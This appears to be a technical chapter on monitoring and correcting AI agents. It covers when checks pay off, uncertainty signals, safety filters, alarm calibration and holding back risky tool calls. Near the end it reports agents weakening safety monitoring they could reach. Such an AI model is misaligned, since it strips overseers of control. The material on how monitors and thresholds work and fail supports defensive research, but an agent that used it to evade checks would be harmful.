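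Suppose the booking agent is about to buy a ticket for €200, and a ticket with the wrong date would be worthless. A check takes time worth €2. It raises an alarm for 80% of wrong dates and for 10% of correct ones. After an alarm, the agent books again from the start. This fixes a wrong date, but if the date was correct, the agent misses a cheap fare because of the delay, which costs €30.

| Chance that the date is wrong | Saved by correct alarms | Lost to false alarms | Cost of the check | Value of the check |
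|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €16.00 | €2.70 | €2.00 | €11.30 |
| 1% | €1.60 | €2.97 | €2.00 | −€3.37 |

The check is worth doing if the chance of a wrong date is above about 3%. This is the same break-even rule, but with a value assigned to each outcome.

In the second row, an ideal agent would lose only €2.00. It would work out that an alarm is correct only 7.5% of the time, so that booking again saves €15 on average but costs almost €28, and it would ignore the alarm. Extra information never leaves such an agent worse off, apart from the resources spent getting it. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical theory assumes this, and that the assumption fails for agents that use the same model to propose actions and evaluate them. An agent built this way may follow bad advice that it should have ignored.

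One study tested when agents benefit from extra computation, such as trying out several candidate actions before choosing one. Many systems use extra computation when the model's entropy is high, on the assumption that it helps more when the model is uncertain. The table shows the rank correlation between entropy and the actual benefit. A negative number means that extra computation tended to help less, or do more harm, when the model was more uncertain.

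| | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (writing programs) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the reversals to two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain because it has several workable options, in which case comparing them helps. It may also be uncertain because it lacks a fact, and then more thinking about the same information only produces more guesses. Which kind is more common depends on the task and the model. In the settings with the strongest correlations, using the signal in the wrong direction lowered success rates by 23 to 37 points. A builder therefore has to learn from data whether high uncertainty is a reason to intervene.

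### Comparing two continuations of the same run

An ordinary run shows only what happened after the choice the agent or harness made. To measure the value of a correction, researchers reset a simulated environment to an earlier point and continue from there in different ways.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared three options in ALFWorld: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in the 48% where the expert would have failed too. The two groups were mixed together across the whole risk scale, so no threshold on the risk score could separate them. Better calibration doesn't help, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

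The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor on the same information, changing only what it predicted. They scored each version by its *regret*, the utility it lost compared with the best of the three options. Regret was 0.51 when the predictor estimated the risk of failure and 0.09 when it estimated the utility of handing over.

In a further test with 300 new tasks, the language model GPT-5.4 replaced the expert. A controller that used failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Part of this gain may come from better decisions about when to quit rather than when to hand over, since the experiment did not separate the two. The gain was much smaller on maths problems and HotPotQA, where the only help available was having the same model check its own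 answer.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested a milder correction, in which the harness makes the agent look at its surroundings again. They sometimes replaced the agent's observation with an outdated one, then continued each run with and without the extra look. Across 106 tasks, looking again saved 17 runs and spoiled 10 when the observation was two steps out of date, but saved 2 and spoiled 6 when the observation was correct.

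In a separate set of 65 tasks, the extra look saved 10 runs. It still saved 8 of them when the harness hid what the agent would have seen, so the new information was not the main reason looking again helped. Perhaps any interruption can make an agent change course, whether the course was bad or good. Studies that credit the content of a correction should therefore compare it with a correction that has no content.

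### Value of Steering

The largest study of this kind is *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,864 runs by two models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents control by writing code. The researchers returned to every step of every run except the last, inserted a correction, and let the agent finish. They did this separately with four kinds of correction, which gave about 82,000 continuations:

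- *Reflection* has the agent's own model compare the current state with the goal and name the next gap to close.
- *Critic feedback* comes from a critic that checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a better next action.
- *Stronger-model assistance* has a more capable model choose the next action.
- *Memory-based guidance* gives advice based on a list of mistakes that the agent made in other tasks.

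When made at a random step, all four kinds of correction lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. For failing runs, the four kinds overlapped to some extent in which runs they could save, but hardly at all in which step was best for the correction.

The researchers also ranked 14 measures of uncertainty, calculated at each step, by how well they identified failing runs and by how well they identified the steps where a correction helped. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, so the measures that best detected failure were not the best at identifying where to correct. P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its own output is correct, was one of the worst failure detectors for Gemma and was below chance for Qwen. Yet it was the most consistent indicator of which step to correct, though a weak one. In a typical failing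 run, its ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by how much memory-based guidance actually helped.

Finding the mistake is not enough to decide when to correct a run either. In runs that a correction could save, the first step a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third, but corrections helped most around the middle. Corrections also helped less at steps marked as wrong than at steps marked as correct.

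Li, Duan and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, *Value of Steering* (VoS), to predict from all 14 measures how much a correction at each step would change the final score. It uses memory-based guidance, because the other three kinds gave smaller gains and choosing among all four did not help overall. VoS can correct a run in progress at the first step whose predicted value reaches a threshold. It can also go back, after a run has finished, to the step with the highest predicted value and continue from there.

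The threshold limits how many successful runs VoS disturbs. Suppose the training data contain 100 successful runs and the limit is 10%. The researchers find the highest predicted value in each of these runs, then set the threshold so that only 10 runs reach it. They try four limits between 5% and 30% and keep the one that gives the best score on the training data. The limit applies to all successful runs that receive a correction, though only some of those will fail as a result. New runs may differ from the training runs, so the share of successful runs corrected may exceed the limit. When the researchers removed the limit, the gain shrank in nine of the twelve settings.

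VoS improved the score in all twelve settings (three environments, two models, during and after the run), by 7.8 points on average. Almost half of the total gain came from the two settings with Qwen in ALFWorld, and the other ten averaged 4.9 points. Some of the gain came from rerunning part of the task, which the researchers measured by going back to the same steps and letting the agent continue without a message. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without corrections, the gains in percentage points, and the part of each gain that remained after subtracting the effect of restarting without a message.

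| | No correction | During the run: gain | Due to the message | After the run: gain | Due to the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 17.3 |

In ALFWorld, about half of Gemma's gain from correction after the run came simply from having a second attempt. Comparing training targets gives clearer evidence that training on measured outcomes helps. When correction came after the run in AppWorld, Gemma's success rate was 73.4% with VoS, which learns to predict the effect of a correction, and 69.3% when the same monitor learned to predict failure instead.

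Collecting the training data takes a lot of computation because the researchers had to rerun the agent from every step. Each new model, task type and kind of correction also needs its own data. VoS requires token probabilities, and the version that works after the run also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

### When to check and when to stop

So far, the monitor has looked at every step for free. If a check is expensive, such as running a large set of tests, the builder also has to decide how often to do it. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms*, solved this problem for programs that improve an answer the longer they run. At each check, the controller chooses how much longer to work, and whether to deliver the result after that or check again. If q is the quality of the answer at time t, the value of the best plan is

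V(q, t) = the larger of E[U(q′, t + Δ)] and E[V(q′, t + Δ)] − C, for the best choice of Δ

Here Δ is the extra working time, q′ is the quality it leads to, U is the utility of delivering the answer at that point, C is the cost of a check, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first option is to deliver without checking, and the second is to check and decide again. If there is a deadline, the controller can calculate V by working backwards from it.

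Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that is worth €20 if finished and nothing otherwise. Each round of work costs €1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the program. The agent can only tell whether the program is finished by running the tests, which costs €C each time. If it works n rounds between tests and stops when they pass, its expected profit is 20 − (n + C)/(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If it never tests, its highest expected profit is €14.75, which it gets by working four rounds and then delivering the program.

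| Cost of testing | Test every round | Every 2 rounds | Every 3 rounds | Never test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | **€17.00** | €16.67 | €16.00 | €14.75 |
| €1.50 | €15.00 | **€15.33** | €14.86 | €14.75 |
| €3.00 | €12.00 | €13.33 | €13.14 | **€14.75** |

As each test takes more resources, the best plan changes from testing every round to testing every second round, and then to not testing at all. In this example every unfinished program looks the same, so the best interval stays the same throughout a run. In general, the best interval depends on what the last check found. An agent that seems close to finishing may need checking sooner than one that has just begun.

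The method depends on knowing how the work is likely to progress, which the builder of a language-model agent can only estimate from past runs. It also assumes that a check does not affect the work, which was false in the spoiled runs on HotPotQA because each alarm changed what the agent did next.

### Why studies disagree

Vasudev and colleagues found that corrections either hurt or had no effect when the agent already succeeded more than half the time, but VoS and LivePlan (the monitor for coding agents) improved results even when the agent's success rate was above 70%. Both results are consistent with the break-even rule, because its threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

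*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of restarting coding agents after a monitor stopped them because they seemed likely to fail. In a *cold restart*, the same model began the task again with nothing from the stopped run. In the other, it began a new conversation but could inspect the stopped run's code changes and apply them if they looked useful. With Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped 68.3% of the runs that would have failed and 24% of those that would have succeeded. Among the stopped runs, the restart with old changes rescued 28.9% of those that would have failed and lost 8.8% of those that would have succeeded, so r is 0.683 × 0.289, or 19.7%, and d is 0.24 × 0.088, or 2.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other studies, with all figures in percent except the last column, which is in percentage points.

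| | Failure rate (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Disruption rate (d) | Break-even failure rate | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA (100 runs) | 42 | 17 | 19 | 53 | −4.0 |
| Critic, Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld (pilot) | 89 | 12 | 56 | 82 | +4.5 |
| Cold restart, Qwen3.6-27B | 33 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 32 | +0.2 |
| Restart with old changes, Qwen3.6-27B | 33 | 19.7 | 2.1 | 10 | +5.2 |
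| Selective extra look, Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld | 30 | 12 | 1 | 7 | +3.0 |

Recovery rates range from 12% to 20%, and disruption rates from 1% to 56%. Methods that improved results when success rates were already high did so mainly by disrupting few good runs.

One way to spoil fewer runs is to correct fewer of them. The critic intervened at least three times in 78 of the 100 HotPotQA runs. The controller in the last row, from Xiao and colleagues, makes the agent look again only if it predicts that this will help. It intervened in 16% of runs, saving 11 and spoiling 2, and never intervened in the 75 runs with correct observations. It beat a simpler detector that intervened about as often by one point, which could be due to chance.

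The content of the correction matters too. Both restarts in the table followed the same alarms, but the cold restart lost 27.5% of the good runs that the monitor had stopped, because the agent had to repeat work that was already right. The critic's standard warning was only that the agent's action might lead to failure, which gives an agent with a correct answer a reason to abandon it without helping it find a better one.

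Agents also respond differently to the same help. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested an earlier system in which Claude Sonnet 4 sends written advice to a coding agent during the run. The advice raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. The agent's strength alone doesn't explain the difference, since VoS helped agents that were already succeeding on about 70% of their tasks. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports a similar split among agents that operate computers. Recovery attempts improved Qwen3.5-9B's results by about 2% on average, but two agents that were worse at recovering completed fewer tasks because their failed repairs led to further errors.

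A correction often gives the agent extra computation, which could raise success in other ways. The restart with old changes used 44% more tokens than ordinary runs, and the cold restart used 18% more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues did not compare either restart with completing two runs and choosing between them, which would use about 100% more tokens.

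## Avoiding dangerous and irreversible states

Most of the errors described so far make an agent take a few extra steps or, at worst, fail the task. Some actions, such as knocking over a pan of boiling water or deleting the only copy of a file, do damage that can't be undone, so an agent has to check them before it acts. The break-even rule for ordinary corrections gives equal weight to a lost run and a saved run. That is wrong here because failing to flag a dangerous action can do far more harm than flagging a safe one.

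### When to ask first

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that somebody may still need. Deleting a needed folder would cost 1,000, in whatever unit the user prefers. Asking a person first costs 5 in time and delay, and the person always knows the answer. If p is the chance of harm, going ahead without asking costs p × 1,000 on average, so the agent should ask whenever

p > 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

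If an agent asks for approval before deletions that each have a 0.5% risk of causing harm, on average 199 of every 200 questions are unnecessary. So many false alarms would make a monitor of ordinary errors useless, but here 0.5% is exactly the break-even point, where the expected harm from deleting equals the burden of asking. The false alarms still create a practical problem, because a person who has approved 199 harmless deletions may approve the next one without reading it.

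The rule also requires accurate estimates of low probabilities. If an agent estimates a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, it will skip questions it should have asked, and this error won't show up in its AUROC. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 100 actions with a 0.4% risk each never reaches the threshold for asking, but it has a 33% chance of doing harm at least once. Its expected loss is still lower than if it asked every time, about 400 compared with 500. A builder who finds a 33% chance of harm unacceptable has given harm too little weight, or needs to limit the total risk of a run.

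### States from which recovery is still possible

A check for damage can come too late even if no damage has happened yet. Suppose a cart moves along a table marked in squares. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step, and then it moves. If its speed is 3 and only two squares remain before the edge, it will fall even if it brakes at once, because it will move two squares and then one more.

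Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call such a state "doomed" and distinguish it from a visible failure. They use a standard equation from control theory to find these states:

V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the largest V(s′) that any action can reach

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin to failure, which for the cart is the number of squares left, and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin the cart will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. A negative value means the cart will fail whatever it does. The table shows the options at speed 3 with five squares left.

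| Action | New speed | Squares left | V of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Slow down | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Slowing down is the only action that leaves the cart able to recover. A *safety filter* checks every action an agent proposes and replaces any that would leave the agent unable to recover.

The equation assumes the best possible response, which a real system may not have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It calls a state recoverable if, from that state, a particular backup controller avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. For the booking agent, a mistaken payment would be recoverable if the airline still allowed free cancellation and the agent had a tool for cancelling.

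### Handing control to a recovery policy

In most real tasks, nobody can write down the equation's terms, so an agent has to learn which states are dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that does this for robots. It has two *policies*, which are learned rules for choosing actions. The task policy pursues the goal, and the recovery policy steers the robot away from danger.

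1. Before the robot starts learning the task, the researchers record examples of violations, for instance by driving it towards obstacles. A *safety critic* learns from these to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation later on.
2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate is at or below a set level, the robot carries out the action. If it is above that level, the recovery policy chooses a different action that should lower the risk.
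4. The critic and both policies learn from the result. The task policy's data list the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced it.

The critic gives a state a risk of 1 if it already violates a constraint. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by a factor γ, which is usually below 1. If γ is 0.9, a certain violation five steps away has a risk of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The risk limit is therefore not a plain probability, so a builder can't cap the chance of a violation at 0.5% by setting the limit to 0.5%.

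The relabelling in the last step matters because the task policy has to learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Without the relabelling, the robot seldom completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the system on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best earlier method in simulation, and 3 times as high on the real robot. Performance dropped sharply without the recorded violations, so someone first has to cause some damage under supervision to record them. For a task that involved pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

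In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually raised an alarm. The alarm came too late, or the recovery policy could not act on it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the alarm could instead call a human supervisor where a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

### Estimating whether an action can be undone

A safety critic needs examples of harm, but an agent can learn which actions are hard to undo from ordinary runs, without labels. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's *degree of reversibility* within K steps as the highest chance of getting back to the original state in that time, over all ways of acting afterwards.

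An agent can estimate whether it will be able to return to an earlier state by learning the order in which events usually happen. A classifier receives two observations from the same run in random order and learns to tell which came first. A whole glass always comes before a broken one, so the classifier becomes confident about that pair. An open door may come before or after a closed one, so its answer stays near 50%. The estimated chance that the original state comes after the new one is provably at least half the chance that the agent, acting as it did in the data, will return to the original state. An estimate of 5% therefore means that the agent has at most a 10% chance of getting back.

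The agent can receive a penalty for actions with low scores, or the software can block them and make the agent choose again. In a small grid world where walking on grass ruins it, an agent with blocking learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training. With blocking, an agent that otherwise acted at random also balanced a pole for far longer than two standard learning agents, whose best results were 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

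The order of events also depends on the agent's habits, so if an agent always opens its email before its calendar, the classifier may treat opening the calendar as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by training on agents whose behaviour varies. A short time limit can also make a reversible action seem permanent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing one push of a box against a wall took at least 17 moves, so an estimate based on only the next few moves would have classed the push as irreversible.

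*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the classifier with a running average of how often the agent returned to a state within K steps. It also adds a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. Together, these reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a grid game with a cliff along one side. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, which is possible in a simulator but not after a robot has fallen off a real cliff. The running average also depends on how the agent usually moves. If it always walks straight to its goal, it never returns to any state, so all its steps will look irreversible.

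An action that is hard to reverse deserves a closer look, but it is not necessarily dangerous. An agent asked to buy a ticket, for example, has to make a payment it cannot undo. Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would therefore not be enough to identify danger. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent uses a classifier that detects irreversible states to decide when it needs a person to intervene.

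### Safety filters in a learned state space

Robots with cameras need to recognise dangers that are hard to define with a formula, such as a tipping block. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate V inside a *world model*, a program that learns to predict the results of an action. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, and the system then learns V from runs simulated by the world model instead of from real accidents.

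They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The table shows percentages of 50 runs.

| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Earlier safety critic, higher risk limit | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Earlier safety critic, lower risk limit | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Filter in latent space | 80 | 20 | 0 |

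In one recorded accident, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The failure classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. Even a warning at step 14 would have been too late to save them. The filter can prevent such an accident only because it evaluates the predicted next state before the arm moves.

Nakamura and colleagues also used a filter on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. With a policy that had learned a bad grip, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the 15 runs. The filter did not interfere with a policy that had learned a good grip.

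The filter depends on its world model, which can predict wrongly in unfamiliar situations, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with the next observation and making the filter more cautious as the errors grow. Other recent filters let users set the constraint while the robot is running. *AnySafe* (2025) lets them specify it with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets them describe it in plain language.

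A filter can also block too many safe actions if compression removes the difference between safe and dangerous situations. If 20 safe actions and one harmful action look the same in the latent space, the filter can block the harmful one only by blocking all 21. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions, and define *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose group also contains a harmful one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must block at least this share of safe actions to block every harmful action in the data. In a navigation task, overlap was lowest when the filter had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, instead of sharing the planner's. That filter also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

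### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

A filter that detects a dangerous action also has to find a safer one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studied this with simulated robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions into movements. The filter tested each proposed movement in an exact copy of the simulation. If the movement broke a safety rule, such as by pushing an unrelated object, the filter tested 15 alternatives and chose the one with the fewest violations. In one set of long tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while the share that completed the task fell from 88% to 83%.

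Learned critics could not replace the exact simulation. They detected dangerous movements with an AUROC of up to 0.864 over all decisions, but only 0.55 to 0.56 among alternative movements at the same moment. A critic that did not receive the proposed movement also scored 0.864, so the high score mainly reflects how well critics recognise dangerous situations, not how well they identify safe movements. Failure predictors that mainly recognise hard tasks have the same weakness.

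In 43% to 44% of the cases where the proposed movement was unsafe, none of 64 movements from the robot's own model was safe. The filter therefore had two simple fallback motions, which lifted the arm straight up or up and away from the nearest object. Using only these fallbacks, without comparing the other movements, came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate in one set of tasks and within 3.5 points in the other. A simple, well-tested way to retreat may therefore be more useful than a better ranking of the agent's own proposed actions. The exact simulation was too slow for real use, because it took 5 to 8 seconds for an unsafe movement and the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second.

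### Robot failure detectors

Other monitors watch a whole run and raise an alarm so that the robot can stop or call for help. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the activations of a vision-language-action model, and tests it on tasks it was not trained on. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when the current run looks too unusual.

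| | *SAFE* | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Moving and placing objects: 18 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm | 4 simulated tasks, plus folding a towel and cleaning up a spill on real arms |
| Detection | Average AUROC of 0.78 on new simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy of 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms |
| Time of alarm | Often early in the run, and possibly before the failure | On average before a successful run would have ended |

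*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so random guessing gives 50%. The FAIL-Detect figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several scores in each setting. In *SAFE*'s tests, signals based on token probabilities did much worse, with an average AUROC of at most 0.62 on new tasks.

*SAFE*'s success can't come only from recognising hard tasks. In one of its simulators, each test used a single new task and so only compared attempts at that task, and the AUROC was still 0.85. However, the AUROC uses the highest score in each run, which may come after the failure.

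Both papers measure how far into a run the alarm comes, which doesn't show how much time remains to prevent harm. In several of FAIL-Detect's examples, the alarm came just as an object slipped from the gripper. Such an alarm can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to keep a glass from falling.

### Calibrating the alarm

Both detectors score every step and set the alarm threshold by *conformal calibration*, which limits the rate of false alarms. In the simplest version, the builder collects 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, and accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs. A single high score can trigger an alarm, so the builder takes the peak score from each run and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 peaks.

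If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With n runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the peak with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest peak.

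Using peaks matters because a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would become a 64% chance of at least one over 20 independent steps. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the run, but the limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A detector that gave random scores would satisfy it and might catch only 5% of failures. To limit missed dangers, Mootz and colleagues calibrate on harmful actions instead. With 99 harmful actions and a 5% limit, the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest harmful score. A new harmful action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through, but nothing limits how many safe actions the filter refuses. When harm is far worse than a question, it is better to limit missed dangers than needless refusals.

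Even with this limit, if one in ten proposed actions is harmful, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in 100 independent steps can be as high as 39%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of runs that the builder might have collected. With a single set of 99 runs, the true rate has about a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%. The guarantee also fails when conditions change. When the towel started out crumpled, which was rare in training, thresholds from ordinary runs sometimes led FAIL-Detect to mark nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues got better results by calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but a builder can collect those only after the robot has succeeded in those conditions.

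### Holding back state changes in software

Software agents have an advantage over robots, because the harness receives every tool call before it runs and can hold it until a check finishes. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, a system that uses this advantage to divide actions into two kinds. A *read*, such as looking up an order, doesn't change the outside world, so deleting it from the record is enough to undo it. A *state change*, such as cancelling the order, stays in effect even if the agent's record of it is deleted.

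A small model drafts the steps. Its reads run immediately, so each new step builds on real results. When it proposes a state change, the harness holds that action while a much larger model reviews the draft. The larger model accepts the steps up to the first one it considers wrong and replaces that one. For example, if a customer wants a refund, the small model might find the account, open the order, check the policy and propose an exchange. The larger model would accept the three reads and replace the exchange with a refund. Six reads in a row, or eight in one benchmark, go through without review.

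The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average time per task.

| | Small model | Large model | SpecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 80.0 (70 s) | 86.0 (305 s) | 86.0 (126 s) |
| Retail service | 80.4 (46 s) | 88.6 (162 s) | 87.7 (88 s) |
| Food delivery | 34.0 (86 s) | 48.0 (197 s) | 44.5 (135 s) |
| Business workflows | 6.8 (60 s) | 15.2 (307 s) | 10.5 (175 s) |

SpecAgent saved time but used 30% to 87% more computation than the large model alone, because the reviewer has to read the whole record. In retail tasks, reviewing every draft, even those that only read data, more than tripled the calls to the large model and lowered the success rate. The success rate also fell to 82.5% when the reviewer accepted only the exact step it would have taken itself.

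Wang and colleagues designed SpecAgent mainly for efficiency, and they counted completed tasks instead of harmful actions. Their results therefore show that holding back state changes reduces task completion only slightly, but they don't show how much damage it prevents. The large model's replacement actions also run without a second review.

Whether an action reads information or changes state is an imperfect guide to its risk. A web search can reveal confidential text to an outsider, and a command that appears to list files may also change them. Many state changes, such as saving a draft, are easy to undo. A builder should therefore classify each tool by the worst harm it could plausibly do, and use the severity of that harm to decide which actions run immediately, which go to a second model for review, and which wait for a person's approval.

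All of this fails if the agent can switch off the check. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring they could access. The monitor, its thresholds and its logs should therefore belong to an account that the agent can't change. The harness should also hold the credentials for dangerous actions and block those actions whenever the monitor stops responding. In the booking example, the harness would keep the card number and release it only after the check had passed, so no payment could go through without a working monitor.

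## Finding wasted and mistaken steps in a finished run

A monitor has to judge each step before it knows how the run will end. A reviewer who looks at a finished run knows the outcome, and can use it to make the next attempt shorter or to decide which part of the agent to fix. The reviewer may be looking for any of these:

- A *redundant* step could be deleted. The booking agent opens a page of hotel offers and closes it again.
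- A *detour* could be replaced by something shorter. The agent clicks through four menus to reach a page that the home page links to directly.
- A *harmful* step caused later trouble. The agent types "Copenhagen" into the "From" box.

Planning research has an exact method for finding redundant steps and a good one for finding detours, but finding the step that made a run fail still depends largely on judgment.

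### Plans that work without some of their actions

A plan works if the facts each action depends on are true when the action begins, and the goal is true at the end. Fink and Yang's *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993), which builds on their 1992 paper, defines an action as redundant if the plan still works without it.

Testing one action at a time misses some waste. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and a robot has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It follows this plan:

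1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move A from the table onto B.
3. Move A from B back to the table.
4. Move B from the table onto C.
5. Move A from the table onto B.

Moves 2 and 3 put A on B and then take it off again, which achieves nothing, but neither move can be removed alone. Move 3 is impossible unless move 2 has put A on B, and if only move 3 is removed, A stays on B and the robot can't lift B. Fink and Yang therefore call a plan *perfectly justified* only if no group of actions can be removed from it and still leave a working plan.

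*Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes Action Elimination, an algorithm that finds many such groups. Fink and Yang had published essentially the same method earlier. The algorithm tentatively deletes one action and simulates the rest of the plan, dropping any later action that has become impossible. If the shortened plan still reaches the goal, the algorithm removes all these actions permanently. Otherwise, it restores them and tries the next action.

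| Action deleted | Later actions that become impossible | Goal reached? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 5 | No | Restore all |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Remove 2 and 3 |
| 4 | None | No | Restore |
| 5 | None | No | Restore |

The three remaining moves are the shortest possible plan here. For a plan of n actions with at most p required facts each, the running time grows in proportion to n² × p, so the method is fast even on long plans.

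Action Elimination does not always find the largest set of removable actions. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, give an example that amounts to switching on three lamps. The first action turns on lamps 1 and 2, and the second turns both off. The next three turn on lamp 1, then lamp 3, then lamp 2. Action Elimination deletes the first two actions, because they form a loop that leads back to the start, and keeps the other three. But the first and fourth actions alone would light all three lamps, so deleting the loop removes the most efficient step in the plan.

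Nakhost and Müller describe a worse case, in which three of four actions could be removed but the algorithm removes none. One of the three destroys a fact the goal needs, another restores it but destroys a second fact, and the last restores the second fact. Deleting any one of them leaves some damage unrepaired.

Choosing which actions to delete from a plan is hard because whether one can be removed depends on which others stay. A plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion subsets, and finding the best one is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast on every plan. In practice the problem is often manageable. Salerno and colleagues turn it into a new planning problem, in which a planner goes through the original actions in order, either applying each at its usual cost or skipping it at zero cost. The lowest-cost solution is the lowest-cost plan that deletion can produce. With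 a limit of 30 minutes per plan, their simplest version solved 683 of 700 cases. On average, more than 85% of the actions could be identified quickly as necessary, leaving few to decide on.

The same tests also measured waste in ordinary planning programs built to find any plan quickly. Two of the programs averaged about 4% redundant actions, one averaged 12% and another 23%. In some types of task, more than half of the actions were redundant.

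Deletion can't shorten a detour, because every click through the four menus is needed to reach the page by that route. Nakhost and Müller's second method looks for shortcuts by exploring a limited number of states near each state in the plan. It then joins what it finds into one map and searches that map for the shortest route from start to goal. It can also combine the best parts of several plans for the same task. A builder could try this with a language-model agent's recorded runs if software can tell when two runs have reached the same state.

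### Steps that gather information

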